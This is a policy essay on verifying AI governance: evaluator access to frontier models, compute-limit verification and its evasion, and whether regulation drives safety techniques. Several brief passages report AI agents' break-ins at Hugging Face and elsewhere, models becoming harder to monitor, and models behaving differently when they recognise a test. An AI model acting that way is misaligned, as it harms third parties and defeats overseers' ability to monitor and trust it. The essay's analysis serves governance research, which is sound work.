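Companies have good reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. The report, which Google supported, does not cover government regulators, but a regulator's copy of a leading model would be at least as attractive to thieves. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an attacker work out its size and design.

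The usual solution is structured access, in which the auditor runs chosen experiments through a controlled interface and the weights never leave the company. Auditors can also work on the company's premises, using accounts that expire automatically. Both arrangements let the company watch what the auditor does, so the Commission's power to switch off logging is useful. But switching off every log would create a new security risk, because some records help catch thieves or careless inspectors. An independent party could keep the records instead.

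Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that can also certify a model's version, offer stronger protection to both sides. In Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, a company would claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The verifier would repeat the company's probe and other internal tests inside an enclave, without seeing the weights or training data. The company and verifier would agree on a computing budget beforehand, perhaps one day on a single advanced chip, and the verifier would publish the result even if the tests failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is already possible for probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they call running the full set of tests on models above about 400 billion parameters aspirational.

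Apollo Research suggests a simpler principle, parity between internal and external evaluators. If a company's own staff used activations to test a model, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it. If the company can make a model treat a test as real, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies and would benefit from this rule, but the rule is sensible because it requires no judgement about which methods are best, and because a company can't easily call a method too dangerous or immature for outsiders while relying on it for its own safety claims.

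Giving outsiders the same access as employees does little when a company never looks inside its models, because outsiders would not be entitled to look inside either. It could even discourage a company from building inspection tools, since it would have to share them. The July regulation avoids this problem for the European Commission by letting it ask for more access than employees have.

The Commission also needs people who can use the access. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but the regulation requires it to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. Apollo Research, for example, says it has worked with all the leading AI companies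 on pre-release tests. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could make it easy for a company or critic to question the independence of many of the people who know best how to inspect these models.

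## Whether limits on computing power can be verified

Checking how much computing power a company has used should be easier than checking whether its model is honest. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. This is why *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, builds its main proposals around chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies have enough chips to train a leading model. Inspectors would therefore have few companies to watch.

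### How much compute a threshold allows

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26. Aaron Scher of MIRI and colleagues have proposed a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

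A regulator can estimate the total from the number of parameters (the weights a model learns) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

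6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25,

more than three times the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model of about this size, took 3.8 × 10^25.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Developers often get about 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. Reaching 10^25 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore takes

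10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2,900 chips.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. The largest data centres are hard to hide because regulators can track their size and power use with satellite images and electricity grid records. But the 2,900 chips needed to reach the European threshold could fit inside an ordinary data centre, so the threshold already covers projects that satellite images might miss.

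### Counting and locating chips

MIRI describes a low-tech way to track chips, in which inspectors visit data centres and compare the chips they find with a register of who owns each one. The register would have to be nearly complete. If 0.3% of a million chips were unaccounted for, those 3,000 chips would be enough to pass the European threshold in 100 days.

Smuggling makes such gaps likely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A register based on Nvidia's sales records would therefore list some chips in the wrong country from the start.

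Signal delay can show roughly where a chip is without anyone visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is usually about 100 km. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area further.

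A fast reply to a server shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, because the operator can always add a delay. A regulator should therefore require proof that chips are somewhere permitted, and treat a failure to reply as a warning sign. A skilled cheater might still extract a chip's secret key and put it in a computer close to the server.

Signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited second-hand in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Signal delay also doesn't show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

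### Checking what the chips did

Knowing where 10,000 chips are doesn't reveal whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verifiers also have to check that the operator described its declared work truthfully and that it did no undeclared work.

To let a verifier check declared training, the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier a hash of each saved copy. With these hashes, the verifier can detect later changes to the copies without seeing the weights in advance. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, gets the weights and data for those intervals, and reruns the training on a computer it trusts. If the operator was truthful, each rerun ends with weights whose hash matches the next one the operator provided.

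If the operator falsified 1% of the steps, the probability that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the training run, so in a run of 100,000 steps, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the work. But if the operator falsified 0.1% of the steps, those checks would catch it only 26% of the time. Small falsifications can matter, because changing a finished model's behaviour takes far less compute than training it. Scher's proposed treaty sets a limit of 10^23 operations for fine-tuning, a tenth of its limit for training.

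This check is simple only if an honest rerun gives exactly the same numbers, and often it doesn't. Suppose a chip rounds every result to three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together.

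A hash changes completely if even one digit differs, so the verifier would have to compare the numbers themselves and accept small differences. A dishonest operator could exploit that tolerance by hiding messages in the last digits of a model's answers or by running extra work alongside the declared work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the MIRI work on reproducing rounding errors, shows how to avoid most of this problem when a model is answering questions.

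Cankaya found that two chips of the same type, rented from different cloud companies, gave identical results if they used the same software and settings. Identical reruns differed only for some compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Adding other users' requests to a batch usually changed the numbers, but the content of those requests made no difference. An operator therefore has to record how many requests it processed together, but the verifier doesn't need to read the other users' requests.

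Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every rounding step on four types of Nvidia chip. It reproduced a complete calculation for a model with 4 billion parameters. The experiments covered running models, not training them, so the training check above may still need some tolerance. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), replaying saved stages of training takes little computation but gives statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees.

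Undeclared work is harder to detect, because an operator can leave a training run out of its records. Baker and colleagues propose measuring a data centre's power use and checking that the declared work accounts for it. If the measurements are accurate to 5%, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 500 of them, or about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. That is well below the European threshold but above the limit in Scher's treaty.

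Recording devices on the network cables could narrow this gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic in and out of a group of AI computers, so that a verifier can later compare it with the declared work. The design does not cover hidden data centres, which would have to be found by other methods.

### What rival states could verify

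Harack and colleagues rate five families of international agreement by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
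| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states can already verify all involve sharing or pooling something, and none limits what a country does with its own chips. For data centres, the study proposes that states invest in installing purpose-built verification devices and in building a jointly inspected data centre that could check secret information without revealing it.

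The five-year estimate rests on cautious assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. But the estimate also depends on a serious effort, and five years may be too long because the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, according to IFP, an American think tank.

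Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without giving a date. They describe six layers of verification and think each could eventually verify compliance on its own. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. The other three layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Operators could probably get around these three until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems.

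If each layer caught a violation half the time and their failures were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But some failures would probably coincide. In a country that punishes informants severely, employees may be equally afraid to report a violation and to admit one in an interview. The two studies agree, but they are less independent than they seem because Miles Brundage co-wrote both.

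Engineers began testing some of these ideas on real hardware in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot at Amodo that records network traffic and reruns work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The rack holds far fewer chips than a leading developer's data centre, and Amodo's description gives no results yet. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its results, including failures. IFP wants the US government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre.

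### Ways around a limit

Distributed training is the most serious technical threat to compute limits. Chips normally exchange updates constantly over fast connections inside one data centre. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets small groups of chips in different places each train their own copy of a model for a while, then combine the changes over the internet.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, modelled a developer trying to evade detection in this way. Each group has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the size above which Scher's treaty would require registration. The groups have ordinary 100-megabit connections and about two years to finish. The last column of the table below gives the size of an efficient run in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model.

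| Operations reached | Groups | Cost of hardware | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^26 operations, the developer would get a model only about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the compute. One reason is that small groups lack the memory for a very large model, so they train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. The project would also need about 75,000 chips, and somebody would probably notice such a large purchase. Reaching the European threshold takes only 544 chips, which are much easier to buy unnoticed.

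The estimates for the largest projects are also the least certain. The biggest published distributed training run used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the 10^24 that Scher's treaty would allow and roughly 200 times less than 10^26. Rahman took the efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Distributed training is therefore already a practical threat to a limit of 10^24, but using it to exceed 10^26 is much more speculative.

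Monitoring internet traffic would do little to stop it. The groups can reach 10^25 operations with less than 40 megabits a second each, which is slower than the average American household's connection, and they can disguise their traffic patterns. Rahman prefers a chip register, location checks, whistleblower programmes, and a rule requiring owners to register clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing power.

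*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a harsher critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would mean controlling distributed computing in general. This objection would be strong against a rule covering every laptop, but it is weaker against one covering only specialised AI chips, which are far more efficient for AI work and come from a handful of companies. Still, lowering the number of chips at which a rule applies means inspecting more small owners, most of them innocent.

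Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less effective even if everyone obeys it. Rahman uses an estimate that the main phase of training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in just over two years. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up, but then it covers smaller and smaller projects. Scher's treaty would try to slow algorithmic research too. Rahman assumes that efficiency would then improve by 50% a year, so the same tenfold fall would take nearly six years. But a limit on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a new algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper.

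Developers can also shift compute from training a model to running it, by letting it reason for longer or taking the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviewed counts the compute used to run a model.

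Regulators could respond by monitoring how companies run their models. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for this monitoring and found that companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of them, but that none would be adequate against a state determined to cheat. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Regulators can still use a training threshold as a first filter to choose which models to test, and those tests can let the models reason at length and make many attempts.

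Monitoring how people use models also intrudes on their privacy more than counting chips does. This is part of a broader worry that governance tools could become surveillance tools. Nvidia has raised a related objection to remote "kill switches", saying they would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

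A location check only requires the chip to sign a number, so it doesn't need a kill switch. Workload checks are more intrusive, because a verifier who reruns a sample may see customers' data unless sealed hardware hides it. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. These safeguards are sensible, but the limit on project size exempts the small groups that distributed training depends on. A government can't fully protect small users from inspection and also rule out a secret project spread among them.

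### The Chip Security Act and talks with China

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it almost unanimously in March 2026, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*. The act would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on exported advanced AI chips, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them.

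On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Act and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the lawmakers needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Act is therefore likely to pass, but as of 4 December it was not yet law.

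The political argument has been partly about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

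Nvidia has since made the association's position harder to defend. On 30 November, it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify a chip's identity and location for government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no starting date and hasn't said what will happen to companies that refuse. It also says the software relies on signed reports that are available only on Nvidia's newest generations of chips.

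The Chip Security Act may turn out weaker than its supporters hope. The version that the House committee passed, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to act and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners will have time to move the evidence unless inspections are random or at very short notice. This criticism is fair, but the department could answer it by writing stricter rules than the Act requires.

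Even a strict version would check only where chips are, not what they compute, so it would not verify a limit on training. It would help enforce American export controls and could help expose distributed training.

The United States and China have no agreement to verify limits on computing power. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures before either side needs them. Amodo suggests that the two countries might want to check, for example, that certain chips are only running models, or that a model in use is the one that passed agreed tests.

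Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. A reader of an online version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that a government could secretly build another data centre. The reply was that this problem is very important but outside the proposal, and more political than technological. Countries would still need to track chips or rely on their spies.

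American policy currently has conflicting aims. IFP recommends both tighter chip controls and preparations for cooperation, but China may have little reason to open its data centres to a country that is trying to restrict its supply of chips. Better verification might eventually ease this conflict. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use exported chips, it could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules.

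### Does this count as safety research?

None of these checks makes a model safer. A chip in a known location can train a deceptive model as easily as an honest one, and a complete record of a training run doesn't show that the result is safe. Most compute verification is therefore technical AI governance but not technical safety research.

Compute verification and compute limits complement each other, because rivals are unlikely to accept a limit that nobody can check. Harack and colleagues point out that better ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 nuclear treaty possible. But this shows that governance needs engineers, not that it needs people who study how to align models, which weakens chip tracking as evidence that safety research and governance are complements.

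Like a ban on superintelligence, a permanent ban on large training runs would substitute for safety research, while a temporary limit could complement it.

Verification and safety research are most closely connected when a company may deploy a model only after it passes a safety test. Verifiers can check that the company ran the agreed test on the right model, but as Baker and colleagues stress, somebody else has to work out whether the test addresses the danger. Suppose every developer of a dangerous model tries to cheat, verifiers catch 90% of them and make them run the test properly, and the test identifies 20% of dangerous models. The rule would then stop 18% of dangerous models. Perfect verification would raise that to 20%, while a test that identified 60% would raise it to 54%.

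## Whether regulation creates demand for safety techniques

A company that must pass a safety test has a reason to pay for whatever helps it pass. If AI companies respond to regulation in this way, governance makes technical safety research more valuable and may lead to research that nobody would otherwise have funded. In most of Steinhardt's examples, a new technology made a rule possible, but a rule can also lead to a new technology.

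### How a rule can create demand

The most direct way for regulation to create demand for safety techniques is to require a result and let companies work out how to reach it. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007), a study of American car makers, explains that if a law instead names a particular technology, companies have to buy it but have little reason to invent anything better.

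"State of the art" clauses, such as the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, raise the required standard as research advances. This can discourage a company from inventing something, because the invention may increase its own costs. California passed a similar rule in 1960 that required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had certified two workable devices. Car makers said they couldn't comply before the 1967 models, but they complied for the 1966 models after the state certified four devices from outside suppliers in 1964. The US Justice Department later sued the car makers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. A state-of-the-art clause therefore works best when people outside the regulated companies can also advance the technology.

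The effect of a fine depends on its size and on the chance that a company will have to pay it. Take a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, or €600 million in this case. If the company sees a 5% chance that the regulator will catch it breaking a rule, its expected loss is

0.05 × €600 million = €30 million.

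A technique that guarantees compliance is worth buying at €10 million but not at €50 million. If the chance of detection doubled from 5% to 10%, it would be worth buying at €50 million too. These figures assume the maximum fine, which regulators rarely impose.

Under liability, a company pays for its victims' losses instead of a fine. This can encourage safety techniques that no regulator has thought of, because the company has to pay for the harm however it came about. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a non-profit has already sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Liability is a weaker incentive when victims can't trace the harm to a company, or when the harm is greater than the company could pay for.

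Governments can also create demand as customers. In the mid-1980s, when few American cars had airbags, the federal government ordered about 5,000 Fords with them for its own fleet. A health service could similarly refuse to buy any AI system without a way to prove which version is running.

Public research money mainly increases the supply of techniques. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million, pays for alignment research whether or not any company has to use the results. But a state-of-the-art clause could later require every developer to use some of those results.

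### Techniques and paperwork

A company can often reduce its expected fine without making its product safer. For example, the company above might cut its chance of a fine from 5% to 1% by spending €1 million on documents that look convincing.

| Choice | Cost | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | 5% | €30 million | €30 million |
| Buy the technique | €10 million | 0% | €0 | €10 million |
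| Buy the paperwork | €1 million | 1% | €6 million | €7 million |

The paperwork is the better buy. Once the company has it, the technique would save only another €6 million, so the company won't pay €10 million for it. But if the regulator could test the product and the documents reduced the chance of a fine only to 4%, the paperwork would cost €25 million in total, and the technique would clearly be the better buy. The fine is the same size in both cases, so the demand for the technique comes from the regulator's ability to tell it apart from the paperwork. For AI, much of that ability has to come from technical AI governance.

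Some documents are useful in themselves, such as a record of a model's tests, which can help another engineer find a mistake. The problem is documents that satisfy the rule but contain no useful information.

Companies can also arrange their business so that a rule doesn't apply, which creates demand for lawyers. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call conduct on the line between legal avoidance and evasion "avoision". They sort it by whether a company tries to fall outside the EU AI Act, qualify for an exemption, or land in a category with lighter duties.

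### Catalytic converters

The best historical case of regulation creating demand for a technology is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less pollution by 1975. Nobody knew how to build an affordable car that met this standard. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) calls such a policy "technology forcing". The market was not going to supply cleaner cars by itself. Phil Myers, then president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers wouldn't choose to pay more for them (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

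The industry fought the deadline, and executives including Ford's Lee Iacocca warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Five manufacturers asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 standards, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), and they got weaker interim ones. Congress later postponed the full cuts to 1980 and 1981. Even so, first-generation catalytic converters arrived in 1975, and most new cars had a more advanced three-way version by 1981, according to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that the 90% cut cost about $746 per car.

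To find out whether the law had caused the innovation, Lee and colleagues collected 2,098 successful patent applications for emission controls from 1970 to 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the required devices, and tested whether companies patented more when that cost rose. They controlled for the total number of car patents, in case car makers were inventing more overall.

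Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two toughest laws, and the association was stronger in the first period. It held for both car makers and their suppliers. Patenting began to fall in the mid-1970s as the deadlines were pushed back, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s.

Patenting rose and fell with the rules, which is fairly strong evidence that the law mattered, but public anger about smog could have caused both the law and some of the research. Lee and colleagues also note that patenting may have fallen because companies already had the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s and needed time to perfect it more than they needed new inventions. Patents also measure inventive activity better than they measure cleaner air.

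The law turned the catalytic converter from a known idea with no market into a standard part of a car. The engineer Eugène Houdry had patented one in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Converters couldn't work until unleaded petrol reached filling stations in 1975, when the EPA was already phasing out lead.

Technology forcing doesn't always work so quickly. Gerard and Lave compare the Clean Air Act with a 1969 attempt to mandate airbags, which didn't become compulsory in all new American cars until the late 1990s. They argue that how officials implement such a policy strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads.

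The Clean Air Act also led to limits that inspectors could measure, an advantage that AI laws lack. For example, an inspector could run a car on rollers to check that it emitted no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Nobody could check compliance with a similar rule requiring a 90% cut in deception by AI agents, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Unlearning and watermarks

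Machine unlearning, which removes something from a trained model, predates the European privacy law that is often credited with producing it. Cao and Yang introduced the term in a 2015 paper, before the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Later researchers regularly cited this right as a reason for their work, so the law probably increased research on a problem that already existed.

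One of the best-known methods, which Bourtoule and colleagues published as *Machine Unlearning*, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To erase one person's record, the company retrains only the model that used it. With 20 parts, that takes about a twentieth of the work. The saving shrinks if requests arrive together. Twenty requests that fall at random will affect, on average,

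1 − (19/20)^20 ≈ 64%

of the parts. The method also doesn't suit a chatbot built as one very large model.

Companies have had easier ways to respond than unlearning. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the information but could block answers that mentioned the person's name. A block hides the data from users but leaves it in the model. If regulators accept such filters, they create demand for filters rather than unlearning. Demand for unlearning would be much stronger if a company otherwise had to delete the whole model. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that deletion could be an appropriate remedy when a company had trained a model on unlawfully processed data.

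Watermarking is a clearer case of a technique that companies had but didn't always use. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text and had debated for about two years whether to release it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Requiring every company to watermark removes most of that disadvantage, so a mandate can create demand even when no company would gain by acting first.

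Article 50 of the AI Act now contains such a mandate, requiring providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that machines can detect. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account costs and the state of the art. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, when companies had to start using labels or digital watermarks (Fortune, 2026).

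Article 50's wording should reward better watermarks, because each improvement raises what is feasible. But it also lets a company argue that a durable mark is too expensive. A tag in an image file's metadata costs almost nothing, but it disappears when somebody takes a screenshot. It is too early to tell whether Article 50 will create demand for durable watermarks or for tags, because that depends on how strictly regulators read "robust". Google had already introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023, a year before the Act became law.

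### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a law can require a safety technique and still lead to very little use of it. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to choose candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

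The central measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires employers to publish this ratio but sets no minimum, so even an employer with a very low ratio complies if it publishes the figure. An employer may buy a fairer tool to avoid embarrassment over an audit, but only if it decides that it needs an audit.

For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 published audits, under 5%. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it, and outsiders can't see which tools they use. The title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

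The city's enforcement did little to change the calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective". The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same number and found 17 possible violations that the agency had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). On those figures, the agency caught about one possible violation in 18, and only among companies it had chosen to examine. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation and can accumulate daily, but an employer that doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to worry about them.

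The law did create some demand for software. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their auditing company, Eticas, built to make compliance easier. They adapted a broader method for finding bias to the law's specific requirements, and the paper discusses the limits of those requirements. Employers can buy the broader audit, but they have a reason to buy only the minimum the law requires.

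The rules also left important technical choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists these as how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore sell very different audits under the same name, and an employer that only wants a certificate will prefer the cheaper one. Local Law 144 failed partly because it created an obligation without giving anyone a good way to check whether employers had met it.

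### What California dropped

California nearly created direct demand for outside safety checks on the most advanced models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

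Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 kept SB 1047's claims about catastrophic risk but removed the means of verifying them. They overstate the change by listing civil penalties among the losses, since SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That maximum would have exceeded $10 million, because the bill covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

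At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $50,000 under SB 53 and would have been at least $500,000 under SB 1047. Neither is enough to make a leading AI company buy a $10 million technique. Losing SB 1047's requirement to hire auditors mattered more. A regulator can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, so nearly every covered developer would have had to hire one, and auditors would have had a reason to compete by offering better methods.

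SB 53 still creates some demand. Companies have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, so one that used none may look careless. They can also face penalties for not following their own frameworks, which encourages them to do what they promise, but also to promise little.

Seth and Sankarapu expect this problem to continue. They describe an "incentive gradient", in which the rush to release models, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests favour evidence that is quick to produce. They think that once one law accepts such evidence, the next will probably do the same. They do not claim to have proven this, but New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also rely on disclosure.

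### Europe's standards and first investigations

The EU has delayed some legal duties because the technical work they depend on wasn't ready. The EU AI Act relies on formal standards to explain what its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, mean in practice. The committee writing those standards began work in 2021 and missed both of its 2025 deadlines, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on whether the standards were ready. Uuk notes that a duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights now applies from 2 December 2027.

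This arrangement weakens demand because companies help to write the standards, and they can gain by working slowly if a late standard delays their duties. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab told the 2026 conference that everyone wants standards, but incentives often favour the laxest version or the slowest process. By contrast, Congress set the target and the date for cars before anyone had a method for meeting them. It had to postpone the date too, but by then companies had spent years on the problem.

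The Code of Practice for general-purpose models came on time. Expert chairs began work in September 2024, and the Commission confirmed that the code was adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties took effect. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not. The Commission has said that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, which is a modest incentive to join.

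The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and first created demand for information from companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and MLex (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes that the office expected companies to have their technical documentation and compliance arrangements ready.

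The fines make this emphasis on documents likely. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for ignoring a request as for breaking a safety duty, €600 million for the company with €20 billion in turnover. But the office always knows when a company hasn't answered. If it imposed the maximum for every violation it found, ignoring a request would cost the company €600 million, while a hidden safety failure with a 5% chance of detection would cost an expected €30 million.

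The questions can still lead to technical work. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that they cover security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices after their models' break-ins, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. A company that has to answer such questions repeatedly may decide that improving its containment is easier than continuing to explain its failures.

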